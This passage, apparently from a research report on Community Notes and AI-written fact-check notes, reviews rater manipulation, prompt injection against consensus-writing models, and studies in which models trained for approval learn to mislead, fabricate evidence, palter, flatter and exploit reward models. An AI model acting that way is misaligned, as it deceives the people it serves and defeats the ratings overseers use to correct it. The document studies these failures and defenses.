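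In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026), an outside developer who has studied election rumors for several election cycles, found that accurate, neutrally worded corrections often fail to win approval. When influential accounts claimed that officials had rigged the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election, human and AI writers both submitted notes, but none passed. DiResta's bot also had trouble getting evidence because many state and local government websites block automated visitors. It often had to wait until a journalist or fact-checker published the same information elsewhere.

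More AI writing has not closed this gap. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found that Community Notes failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the 2026 midterm elections (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026).

### What X has not disclosed about training

CN Grok is the closest known attempt to implement RLCF, which Li and colleagues proposed, because its developers trained it on data about what raters had found helpful. Three of the people who proposed RLCF also co-wrote the Community Writer paper, but that paper does not report whether CN Grok's training used a bridging score as a reward.

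Miller and colleagues say only that the training used "inputs about what people previously found helpful". CN Grok may have learned to imitate old notes with Helpful status, or a reward model may have scored its new drafts by predicting either individual ratings or a note's final status. Imitation would keep the model close to notes that people have already written and approved, while a reward for predicted approval would also favor new kinds of text that the reward model overrates.

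The paper's two appendices cover the quota and the number of ratings notes need, but not the reward. X has released the Community Writer as open-source software. Miller and colleagues say the release includes the prompts and the code for training the models that choose posts and delete notes, but they do not say that it includes the code for training CN Grok. They also do not give the size of CN Grok's training data or describe any penalty for false statements. X's rules prohibit developers from using its interfaces or content to train a foundation model, which may prevent outsiders from repeating the experiment.

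The paper reports results only for the whole system, which includes CN Grok, Grok 4.20, the filters and the deletions, so it also does not show what CN Grok's extra training achieved. The Community Writer's success could come mainly from choosing suitable posts and discarding most drafts, with little help from that training.

### Drafts that people help to revise

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which contributors rate an AI draft and suggest changes. Grok writes the drafts, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. After enough feedback, the system can produce a new version, which people rate again. This feedback gives the model the reasons for people's objections, which a single score does not.

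In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) examined all 19,146 versions of notes written up to early May, which covered 10,600 posts. They also classified the written suggestions and found that about 40% challenged a claim, 21% were mostly about whether the post needed a note, and 5% objected to the use of AI. Almost half of the suggestions contained nothing that anyone could check. The system adopted 38% of criticisms of sources but only 1% of suggestions that just expressed a personal judgment.

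The final version of a note scored higher on average than the first. This is weaker evidence than it seems that revision improved the notes, because the system is more likely to replace poorly rated ones. A note whose first score was low by chance would tend to score higher the second time even if the text had not improved. The raters changed too, since only 41% of those who rated a first version also rated the second.

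De and colleagues studied 285 revisions that adopted at least one suggestion. Scores rose more when a suggestion challenged a claim, and less when it came from someone with a rater factor above 0.5 or below -0.5. Including a link or other checkable details in the suggestion made no significant difference, though with so few revisions the study could have missed a modest effect.

Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same period. A shortage of ratings is one likely reason. The typical collaborative note had five raters, even when De and colleagues combined all its versions, while the typical AI note had 12 and the typical human note 23. The people who rated collaborative notes were also more politically polarized than other raters. However, 76.5% of the posts with collaborative notes had no other note,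 so these notes often covered claims that nobody else had addressed.

### Whether the AI notes are true

The Tow Center, a journalism research institute at Columbia University, has come closest to an independent check. In CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), it reported finding many AI notes that were wrong or lacked important context. One said that an incident in September 2025, during Donald Trump's second term, had happened after his presidency ended. Another dated a video of a large protest in Boston to 2017, but the video was from the previous month's No Kings protests.

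Raters did not approve any of these notes for display. That is encouraging, but the article gives no error rate for displayed or rejected notes, so it does not show how often raters catch such errors. The Boston note did harm even without approval. People shared screenshots of it, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated its claim in a post he later deleted.

R Street's examples suggest that raters reject some AI notes for reasons other than inaccuracy. Many of the Not Helpful notes it describes were factually correct but missed the point, such as one that identified the origin of a character in a joke. A low score is therefore poor evidence that an AI note is false, just as it is for human notes.

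Existing studies of human-written notes cannot fill the gap. The COVID-19 vaccine notes that did so well with expert reviewers, for example, were written long before X allowed AI writers. A language model may make different mistakes from a human volunteer, and raters may find them harder to notice if the writing is neutral and the sources look respectable. A flaw in a single system could also affect thousands of notes when that system writes half of those on display. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* reports interviews with 29 professional fact-checkers, who saw AI writers as a useful complement to their work but not a replacement for it.

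A proper check of accuracy would start with a random sample of displayed notes by AI and human writers on similar posts. Fact-checkers would judge, without knowing who wrote each note, whether its claims were true and its sources supported them. They would also need to check rejected notes to find out how much of the displayed notes' accuracy came from the writers and how much from the raters.

X could also test the effect of training more directly. When drafts by CN Grok and Grok 4.20 both pass the filters, the system submits CN Grok's note, and on a random 10% of posts it can also submit Grok 4.20's. Both notes respond to the same post, but only CN Grok was trained on what raters found helpful. If its notes won more approval without being more accurate, that would be evidence that the training had taught it to please raters on both sides but had not made it more truthful. Miller and colleagues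 have not published this comparison.

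## How raters and participants can manipulate the score

Community Notes uses only past ratings to work out which raters usually disagree. A group that controls several accounts can therefore give them rating histories that make them appear to be on opposing sides, then have them all approve the same note. Selvam and colleagues call the result synthetic consensus. A group can also vote down accurate notes that it wants to keep hidden.

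Faking a bridging score is harder than faking popularity, because many accounts with the same apparent viewpoint add little to it. But a small group of accounts could still raise the score if their ratings make them appear to hold different viewpoints. Polis probably has a similar weakness, since it also infers its groups from participants' votes. Preset groups like those on Remesh avoid the problem only if the organizers can check who belongs to which group.

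### How few ratings can change a note's status

Selvam and colleagues tested synthetic consensus offline, on a copy of X's public data from January 2025. They added 100 simulated accounts and tried to spread them evenly over rater factors from −0.5 to 0.5. The accounts ended up between −0.4 and 0.4, a range wide enough for them to pass as people with different views.

The researchers then estimated how many extra ratings would lift a note's intercept above 0.40, the threshold for Helpful status. They looked at notes less than two weeks old, because X locks the status of older ones. The table gives the share of notes that fewer than ten ratings could push over the threshold.

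| Notes with a score below | Fake accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Fake accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (threshold for Not Helpful status) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter of notes) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lowest half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (threshold for Helpful status) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's main result is that up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores are this easy to promote, assuming fake accounts can take up any position that real raters hold. Within the range that the simulated accounts actually reached, the share is 7.0%. Nearly all of these notes are in the second-lowest quarter of scores, where the share must be about 13.5%, because it is only 0.5% in the lowest quarter.

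Some of the below-median notes that Selvam and colleagues call "lower quality" may be accurate, so the 10.7% is not the share of false notes that a group could get displayed.

They put the cost of promoting one note at $30.50, which covers ten phone plans at $3 a month and ten ratings at 5 cents' worth of labor each. This leaves out the work of building up the rating histories. Each simulated account rated 100 other notes, which at 5 cents each would add $50 for ten accounts. Community Notes also requires accounts to be at least six months old. But a group could use the same accounts for several notes, and even a few hundred dollars per note would be a small expense for a political campaign.

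These figures apply to the core algorithm alone, without X's other safeguards, and assume that nobody else rates the note in the meantime. In practice, a note that gains Helpful status becomes more prominent and attracts more ratings, which can make it lose that status. Other simplifications may make manipulation look harder than it is. For example, the researchers chose the extra ratings one at a time, and a better combination might need fewer. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes for xAI, and the lead researcher was an intern there, so they had an interest in showing that the system's defenses work. However, outsiders can check the basic calculation with X's public code and data.

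### When disapproval raises a score

A note's score is the height of its fitted line at viewpoint zero, and a "Not Helpful" rating can sometimes raise it. Suppose 20 people, all at −0.5, rate a note "Helpful". With raters of average leniency and the penalties from the 2022 version, the note scores 0.24. If someone at −1 then rates it "Not Helpful", the score rises to 0.26. A "Helpful" rating from the same person would have left it at 0.24. The line initially slopes down from left to right because the algorithm attributes much of the approval to the raters' shared viewpoint. The disapproval at −1 flattens the line by pulling down its left end. The flatter line predicts more approval at zero, where nobody has rated the note.

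Selvam and colleagues derive the conditions under which a "Not Helpful" rating gives a note a higher score than a "Helpful" rating would. The existing raters must cluster on one side, and the new rater must be farther out on that side. X does not display such a note because it requires Helpful ratings from both sides. A training reward based on a balanced panel of simulated raters would avoid this fault because the panel's ratings would not cluster on one side.

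### Raters who block helpful notes

To measure how often the algorithm makes mistakes, researchers need to know which notes deserve to appear, and they can't determine this from real ratings. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, therefore simulated the notes and raters. They gave every note a true helpfulness and political lean, and every rater a viewpoint and a degree of leniency, then ran X's open-source code on the simulated ratings. Each main data set had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, distributed as unevenly as real ratings.

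In a small test where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm hid only 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7.0% of the notes it displayed were unhelpful. With realistically sparse ratings, it hid at least 30% to 40% of the helpful notes, even though every rater was honest. That share rose above 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. When the notes were highly partisan, almost 80% of the displayed notes were unhelpful.

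An "unhelpful" note here may have fallen just short of the cutoff. In the simplest case, with no polarization, the displayed notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones that should have appeared. Some results also support the idea behind bridging. For example, both kinds of error became less common when people mainly rated notes from the other side.

Truong and colleagues then added bad raters who, without coordinating, voted down notes they recognized as good enough to display and rated the rest honestly. Once bad raters made up about 12% of all raters, no helpful notes appeared. The system has a filter that drops people whose ratings often differ from the provisional results. It worked while bad raters were scarce, but at 12% they had shifted the provisional results themselves.

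Coordinated raters could hide one side's helpful notes without affecting other notes. When they made up about 20% of raters and voted down only helpful notes with a particular lean, none of those notes appeared. This was easier when polarization was higher and when ordinary raters tended to rate only one side's notes. Depending on these conditions, the coordinated group needed between 5% and 19% of all raters to hide 90% of the notes it targeted.

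Twelve percent would be a very large group on X. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) count about 1.3 million people who rated at least one note between January 2021 and December 2025, so 12% would be 156,000. But the most active 20% gave about 80% of the 184 million ratings, or four times the overall average per person. If the share of ratings matters rather than the share of raters, about 39,000 people from this group, or 3% of all raters, could be enough. Needing that many people still makes a breakdown of the whole system unlikely, but a campaign against notes on one subject, or in a language with few raters, would need far fewer.

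Nudo and colleagues also found that the most active raters were more politically polarized than the rest. Raters, especially the more active ones, tended to return to notes on posts by the same authors. When the researchers reran X's algorithm, removing even a small fraction of the most active raters substantially changed which notes appeared. A note's visibility often depended on a few dozen of these raters. They may simply be enthusiastic, so the findings aren't evidence of manipulation, but they do show how few people a manipulator might have to recruit.

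People have publicly tried to organize raters. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a case in which an X account called Shadow of Ezra claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. A note refuting the claim reached Helpful status in about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of its Telegram channel to rate the note as not helpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. CJR found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and one other. The timing suggests that the appeal worked but doesn't prove it, because displayed notes attract more ratings and can lose their status without a campaign.

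### What the defenses cost

Synthetic consensus depends on accounts choosing which notes they rate. X also asks some contributors for ratings, through notifications and a feed called "Needs Your Help". As part of their study, Selvam and colleagues introduced a safeguard on X that calculates a second score from these solicited ratings alone. If the two scores differ too much, the note can't become Helpful.

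If X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, a group would need about 100 accounts for every one that X happened to ask. Under the researchers' cost model, this would raise the cost of promoting a note from about $30 to about $3,000. The 1% is only an example, and the increase was modeled rather than tested in use. Everyone could still rate whatever they like, so X would give up little participation. But a score based on fewer ratings is less precise, so the safeguard would probably hold back some genuine notes by chance.

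X also looks for accounts whose ratings coincide suspiciously often. It can drop their ratings or recalculate scores without them. This works well against a group that reuses the same accounts across notes, but a group that uses its accounts only once leaves much less of a pattern. Honest people who share opinions and follow the same authors can produce similar patterns, so a strict detector would remove some of them too.

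Another check recalculates each score without the most active 0.1% of raters, and notes that then do poorly must collect more ratings. If the pool were everyone who has ever rated a note, this would exclude about 1,300 people. The check makes the system less dependent on a few enthusiasts, but it can also delay notes they supported. It would not exclude new fake accounts until they had rated a great many notes.

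The rule that a note needs at least four Helpful ratings from each side does little against synthetic consensus, because the fake accounts already appear to be on both sides. The rule instead holds back honest notes that few people rate until they get enough approval from both sides.

Selvam and colleagues considered several other defenses. Stricter identity checks would make accounts harder to create but keep out some legitimate contributors. Tests to block automated rating would also slow down human raters, and a higher threshold would delay good notes. X could stop publishing its ratings and code, which would make it harder to work out how the algorithm places each account. But then outsiders could no longer audit the system, and studies like those by Nudo and colleagues and Truong and colleagues would be impossible.

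Goyal and colleagues propose a different defense, a quality-sensitive model that gives more weight to people whose past ratings closely followed the estimated quality of notes. In one test, they altered real data from 2024 so that up to 100,000 active raters behaved badly. A third rated purely by political alignment, a third rated at random, and a third called everything helpful. The model gave these raters an average weight of about 0.5 to 0.6, compared with 1.0 to 1.1 for honest raters.

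In a second test, the new weights weakened coordinated attacks but did not stop them. The researchers simulated 100 groups of 10 to 80 people, each of which voted down well-rated notes from the other side. Depending on group size, the squared change in the notes' scores was 8% to 39% smaller than in the standard model, which means the typical change was only about 4% to 22% smaller.

Neither test included accounts that first appear to disagree and then agree on a target. Such accounts might keep a normal weight, because most of their ratings can look ordinary. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that someone could earn influence by rating honestly and later use it on a few notes. A coordinated group could also shift the quality estimates that the model uses to evaluate everyone. The researchers suggest that new raters could start with no influence and have to earn it, which would make manipulation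 harder but slow the scoring of new notes.

Statisticians often give more weight to predictable sources, since these usually contain less random error. Weighting raters this way would make things worse. Goyal and colleagues found that among Community Notes raters, it favors committed partisans, whose ratings are predictable because they depend so heavily on politics.

### Instructions hidden in participants' opinions

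Participants can also manipulate systems that write consensus statements by including instructions to the language model in the text they submit. For example, someone asked for an opinion can instead tell the model to ignore the other participants. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The Habermas Machine accepts opinions and criticisms, and X's Collaborative Notes accept suggested changes, so both could receive such instructions.

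In his doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested this risk and a defense against it. He reused opinions from the British experiments with the Habermas Machine, on questions such as whether Scotland should leave the UK. He replaced one person's opinion with a hidden instruction and had seven small language models write consensus statements with and without the instruction. A classifier judged whether each statement agreed with the proposal, disagreed with it or was ambiguous.

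Evenly divided groups were the most vulnerable. Instructions to support a proposal turned 79.2% of ambiguous statements into supportive ones, compared with 58% of statements that had opposed it. Direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible worked better than emotional appeals, false experts or invented statistics. This suggests that the models were failing to distinguish opinions from instructions more than they were being persuaded.

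Gudiño-Rosero tested the defense's three layers on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often the statement's position changed after a hidden instruction.

| Defense | Statements that changed position |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A second model deletes suspicious opinions | 47.7% |
| The system also reduces each opinion to a position and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| Developers also train the model to count the positions before it writes | 20.2% |

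The last layer uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for listing each participant's position and working out the majority before writing the statement. Even without an attack, the full defense changed the position of about 15% of statements. Reducing opinions to short lists can also lose nuance.

The first layer deleted 99.3% of the hidden instructions, yet 47.7% of statements still changed position. The instructions can't have caused most of those changes, because they never reached the model. A likelier cause is that untrained models are bad at counting positions, a weakness Gudiño-Rosero also mentions. Much of the gain from the last layer may therefore come from better counting rather than greater resistance to manipulation.

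The attacks were all in ordinary readable language, and Gudiño-Rosero warns that people can design new ones to get past any public detector. The trained model also follows a majority rule, so in a group with four supporters and one opponent, it should write a statement in favor even if the opponent couldn't accept it. A model trained for cross-group approval would need a different target, and this experiment doesn't show how well such a model would resist hidden instructions.

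### When manipulated ratings become training data

On Community Notes, a manipulated rating mainly affects the note that receives it. It can already affect an AI writer's future notes too, because the number the writer may submit each day depends on how its recent notes have done. A group that voted down some of a writer's notes on one subject could reduce the number the writer may submit on others.

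Training a language model on the ratings could spread the effect much more widely, judging from how the training works, though none of these studies trained one on manipulated ratings. Suppose developers use reinforcement learning from community feedback, and fake accounts on both sides approve notes that defend a certain company. The reward model could learn that such notes get cross-group approval. The language model would then get a higher reward for defending the company, even under posts the fake accounts never saw.

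Suppression could spread in the same way. If an organized minority kept voting down accurate notes about vaccines, the reward model would learn to predict low ratings for them. The language model could then learn to write vaguer corrections or to avoid the subject.

Manipulating a reward model would probably take more ratings than manipulating a single note. Ten ratings can change a note's status, but they would hardly affect a reward model trained on tens of millions. The risk is greater where there is little other data, such as on a new subject, in a language with few speakers or among people with an unusual viewpoint. A sustained campaign there could supply much of what the reward model learns.

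The damage would also be harder to repair than on X, which can recalculate its scores without the ratings from a group of fake accounts once it discovers them. A language model trained on those ratings would still be affected by them until its developers retrained it. The developers may not know which of its behaviors came from the fake accounts, especially if the fake ratings also changed the estimates of honest raters' viewpoints.

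Developers have an advantage over a platform like X because they can wait weeks before they train on a rating, while more people rate the same note and X looks for coordinated accounts. X has to act on early ratings because a note is most useful in the first few hours after a post appears. Developers could also rely on a smaller panel of people whose identities they have checked. Fake accounts would have more trouble joining this panel, but developers would lose much of the data and variety that make community ratings attractive.

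## How a model can earn cross-group approval without being honest

Even if every rater is a real person who answers honestly, a model trained on their approval may learn to make false claims. People who disagree about politics can still share a mistake, and the model can then raise its score by repeating it. It can also raise its score by writing vaguely or leaving out facts that one side dislikes.

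### A falsehood that both sides accept

In the earlier example, 95% of group A and 10% of group B approved of statement X, while 65% of each group approved of statement Y. Suppose that Y is true and that a third statement, Z, is false but 90% of each group approve of it. Z might give the wrong year for an old photograph, a mistake that helps neither side. The intercepts below are again calculated without the penalties on large values.

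| Rule | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall approval | 0.695 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Polis's product | 0.095 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Note intercept | 0.185 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Lower of the two groups' approval | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

Z scores highest under every rule. If group B had noticed the error and only 30% of its members had approved, the lower approval rate would have been 0.30 and the intercept 0.26, both lower than Y's. Bridging scores penalize an error only when people are divided over it.

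A model may rarely write statements like Z at first, but training can make them common. Under every rule except the product, Z scores 0.25 higher than Y. With the penalty for drifting used earlier (β = 0.1), training multiplies the odds of Z against Y by e^(0.25 / 0.1), or about 12. A model that began by writing Z 1% of the time and Y the other 99% would end up writing Z 11% of the time. Halving β would raise that to 60%.

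### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

When Li and colleagues proposed RLCF, they warned that a model trained for high helpfulness scores could become very good at writing notes that seem neutral and well supported but are inaccurate. They called this "helpfulness hacking" and expected the risk to grow as models get better at assembling evidence for almost any claim. For cross-group approval this is still a prediction, but researchers have seen something similar in models trained on ordinary approval.

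In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. The question-answering model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could count how often evaluators accepted wrong ones.

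| Task and reward | Change in approval, points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. The trained question-answering model made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and supported them with invented statistics or selective quotations. The programming model wrote less readable code that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

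Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind this study. The code cut the stories so short during training that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using full stories and a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward also rose. They did not rerun the other two experiments or the tests with human evaluators, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

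This criticism weakens the study as evidence about well-designed training. But the flawed setup may be close to normal conditions on Community Notes. Many raters do not seem to check a note's sources, and the network behind Supernotes predicted their ratings from the text of the post and the draft note. A reward model like that would be in much the same position as one that judges an argument about a story it has never seen.

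*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied shopping assistants whose users could see a product's price but not its features. It compared a Llama model before and after training for user satisfaction. When the model had no information about a feature the user wanted, the share of answers claiming that the product had it rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the model's information showed that the feature was missing or unsuitable, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The trained model was still much more accurate on multiple-choice questions about the facts than in its answers to users, so training had mainly changed what it told them. A Democrat and a Republican who wanted the same phone would probably both have liked the false answer.

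### Source checks, accuracy rewards and AI critics

The most direct remedy for unsupported claims is to give the reward model the sources and withhold the reward when the sources do not support the text. The repaired story experiment suggests that this could help, but both the reward model and the model in training received the full story, so the experiment does not show how much either change helped on its own. A source check would also miss some deception. For example, a note can quote a source accurately but leave out the next paragraph, which contradicts the quotation. Wen and colleagues found that such selective quotation caused trouble even for evaluators who checked arguments against the story.

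Developers could also add a separate reward for accuracy. In a simple version, a checker looks for false claims, and a text that it flags loses a fixed amount:

total reward = bridging score − λ × (1 if the checker flags the text, otherwise 0)

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the bridging score is the lower approval rate. If the checker catches 70% of falsehoods like Z and wrongly flags 10% of true statements like Y, Z averages 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and Y averages 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60, so Y scores higher. If the checker catches only half of the falsehoods, Z scores higher, at 0.65. The catch rate may also fall during training, because the model gets more reward for the kinds of falsehood the checker misses.

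In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested several remedies on models trained to persuade. Using records of criminal trials held in London between 1674 and 1913, they had a small Qwen model play the prosecutor and a larger one play a juror. The prosecutor was rewarded mainly for raising the juror's stated probability of convicting. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easier to identify. When the juror's initial probability of convicting was 10%, training raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 in one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 in another. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

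The researchers also counted how many of 11 forbidden strategies, such as misrepresentation and threats, the prosecutor used in each trial.

| Remedy | Effect on forbidden strategies |
|---|---|
| Explain permitted and forbidden strategies in the prompt | 6% to 14% fewer at first, but the benefit faded during training |
| Also fine-tune on honest examples before training | 16% to 45% fewer at first, but much of the benefit faded |
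| Explain the strategies and penalize each forbidden one | 55% to 57% fewer after training |
| Do the same after fine-tuning on a stronger model's honest examples | About 60% to 72% fewer after training |
| Teach the model to recognize fabricated evidence | Almost no change compared with ordinary persuasion training |

The last result shows that a model can detect fabrications almost perfectly and still produce them if they raise its reward. Penalties worked better, but they reduced coercion more than distortion, which is the greater concern here. The models with penalties were also less persuasive than those without. Their average shift grew by 26% to 49%, compared with about 76% and 132% for the two models without penalties. The AI model that supplied the penalties also counted the strategies afterwards, so some of the measured improvement may be due to tricks it no longer detected.

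False claims were among the strategies most strongly associated with larger shifts in the AI juror's view. The juror may have been easier to fool than the people in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where falsehoods did not seem to increase persuasion. Penalizing falsehoods might therefore reduce persuasion less with a human audience. Neither study used approval from opposing groups.

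An accuracy reward also faces a political objection, because someone has to decide what is accurate. Community Notes is appealing partly because many people distrust professional fact-checkers, and a checker chosen by the company could meet the same distrust. Checking whether a source supports a claim is narrower than deciding whether the claim is true, so opposing sides may find it easier to accept.

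AI critics would leave the decision with the raters. Li and colleagues suggest having one AI look for flaws in a note and another defend it before a person rates it. If the critic exposed the error in Z and half of those who had approved it changed their minds, approval would fall to 45% in each group, and Y would win. But nobody appears to have tested this on notes. The critic might make the same mistakes as the writer, especially if both use the same model, and volunteers may not have time to read a debate about every note.

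### Vague wording, missing facts and avoided topics

A model can also please both sides by being vague. "Our elections must be fair and secure" could appeal to people who want stricter identity checks and to people who want easier access to voting, because each group can read it as support for its own policy. Li and colleagues predicted that training on cross-group approval would make notes "optimally inoffensive", but no published experiment appears to have tested this.

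Vagueness is common in language models' political answers. Liang and colleagues had an AI judge look for "weasel words", such as "many experts say". It found them in 36% to 83% of answers to political opinion questions, depending on the model. Weasel words became about 9.8% more frequent on political subjects after models were trained for user satisfaction. These figures need some caution, because a phrase like "may help" can honestly describe uncertain evidence, and human evaluators agreed only slightly about which answers contained such faults.

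The novelty reward that Li and colleagues proposed might make notes less alike, but it would not make them more truthful, since an invented statistic can be as new as a real discovery. A reward for specific, checkable statements would discourage vagueness more directly, but it would need an accuracy check, or the model could earn the reward by making up details.

Leaving out a fact can deceive readers more than vague wording does. For example, a note correcting a false claim about a building contract might have the approval of 78% of each party. Adding the true statement that one party's leader approved the contract might raise approval to 85% among the leader's opponents but lower it to 45% among supporters. If raters are of average leniency and the penalties are ignored, the note intercept would fall from 0.44 to 0.31, below the threshold of 0.40, so the note would pass only if it left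 out the leader's approval.

Related evidence suggests that training can encourage such omissions. In shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues, training for user satisfaction increased paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, by 57.8%. An example is praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. The harmful effect of paltering on users' choices also nearly doubled. In separate tests, asking models to reason before answering increased paltering, by 11.5% for GPT-4o-mini.

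To discourage omissions, a checker would have to compare the text with a list of facts readers need. Choosing those facts is a political judgment. Developers could ask each side to name the most important missing fact and then reward texts that include the ones the checker can verify. But this would conflict directly with the bridging score, and the developers would have to decide how much approval to give up for each fact.

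AI writers deployed on Community Notes already favor posts where a note is likely to pass. This results from how they choose posts and is not evidence that training teaches a model to avoid hard topics. Common training methods compare several drafts for the same prompt, so a hard topic does not put a model at a disadvantage if every draft has to address it. Avoiding the topic can earn a higher reward if the model is allowed to decline or change the subject. Developers can discourage this by choosing the prompts themselves and giving no reward for unnecessary refusals.

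Accepting bland or missing notes can be reasonable for a fact-checking tool if the missing notes are spread fairly evenly. A dull correction still corrects the post, and an absent note adds no new falsehood. The designers of Community Notes accepted a similar trade-off. But if corrections of one party's false claims are harder to get approved, that party benefits from the missing notes. This reasoning also doesn't justify Z, which is neither bland nor missing.

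Cross-group approval works much less well for advocacy. A campaign for an unpopular reform has to say things its opponents reject, and a model that leaves those things out fails at the task. Developers could instead ask opponents whether a message is accurate and fair, without asking whether they support its conclusion. Their politics may still affect their answers, but a strong argument would have some chance of scoring well.

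### Flattery and people the score leaves out

Flattery of individual users is well documented. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which models were sycophantic in 58.2% of cases involving medical and mathematical questions. In another study it cites, simply stating the user's opinion led models to agree with a false belief 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

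Cross-group approval makes flattery harder, because the same text has to please people with opposing opinions. A model could still praise something both groups like about themselves, for example by telling all voters that they see through the experts. It could also blame people who belong to neither group. No experiment appears to have shown that training on cross-group approval produces either kind of flattery, so this is only a prediction. A source check would not catch pure praise, which contains no claim to check. A penalty for empty praise might help, but it would also penalize some harmless friendliness, given how little evaluators agreed in the study by Liang and colleagues.

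A false claim can also win approval from both groups because the people most likely to know it is false are too few to have much effect on either group's approval rate. Suppose a religious minority makes up 5% of each party, and all of its members reject a false claim about their religion. If 95% of the other people in each party approve of the claim, its approval rate in each party is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, the same as for Z.

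Counting the minority as a separate group would reduce the lowest approval rate to zero. But giving every small group a veto would block much accurate writing, and developers may not know in advance which group a text will affect. They could instead ask the people described in a text to check the claims about them, without requiring their approval for everything else.

Small groups may also suffer if the reward model predicts their views badly. Gudiño-Rosero used simulated Swiss lawmakers to rate their parties' press releases and compared the results with ratings based on the same lawmakers' speeches. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats and 0.54 for the Greens. One possible reason is that some parties appear more often than others in the text used to train language models.

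### When predicted approval is wrong

The Z example assumed that the reward model predicts approval correctly. In practice, a model can also get a high reward for text that real raters would dislike. Early in training, a higher predicted score usually means better writing. Later, in what researchers call over-optimization, the model finds texts that the reward model overrates, and the predicted score keeps rising while real quality falls.

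The same thing can happen when a system writes several drafts and picks the one with the highest score. Suppose that a higher score means a better draft except in the top 1%, where drafts score well only because of errors in the reward model. With 10 drafts, the chance that the winner comes from that faulty 1% is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. With 100 drafts, it is about 63%. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under common assumptions, real quality changes direction at most once as this kind of selection gets stronger. Quality may therefore rise to a single peak and then fall. Developers can find the peak, but only with some measurements of real quality.

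Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured over-optimization in two newer models. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to plan research experiments. Untrained copies of the same models supplied the reward, and stronger Claude models stood in for human experts. The stand-in experts' scores rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred training steps. At best, this training produced 8% of the improvement from training directly on those experts' scores for stories, and 39% for research plans.

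The inflated predictions for Supernotes are the closest evidence on cross-group approval. However, that system only selected drafts, so it does not show how far a trained model could exploit such errors.

### How well language models imitate partisan raters

Developers without millions of ratings may want to use a language model to simulate raters. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models descriptions of real survey respondents, including their age, education and party, and compared the models' answers with real people's answers in three American surveys.

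The simulated people were too partisan. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in their answers as it did among real people, and their opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced model tested, exaggerated partisanship the most. A bridging score based on such raters could underestimate how many people would approve of a reasonable statement from the other side, which could push a model to write more blandly than real raters would require.

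Common fixes, such as asking for more diverse opinions or adding life stories, mostly made the simulated people's answers more random. In one set of tests with these fixes, the simulated people were only 33% to 59% as consistent as real people who answered the same questions ten days apart. Bang and colleagues did better by giving each simulated person lasting values and specific disagreements with their party, but the errors were still larger than the differences between two samples of real people.

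A developer could change a bridging score considerably by editing a few sentences in the descriptions of simulated people. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) placed simulated Americans on an artificial social network. With full political descriptions, they almost never followed people from the other party. Removing a few lines about party, past votes, and loved or hated public figures made cross-party ties nearly as common as on real political networks. No version matched all the real data, and adding nonpolitical interests did not reduce the polarization.

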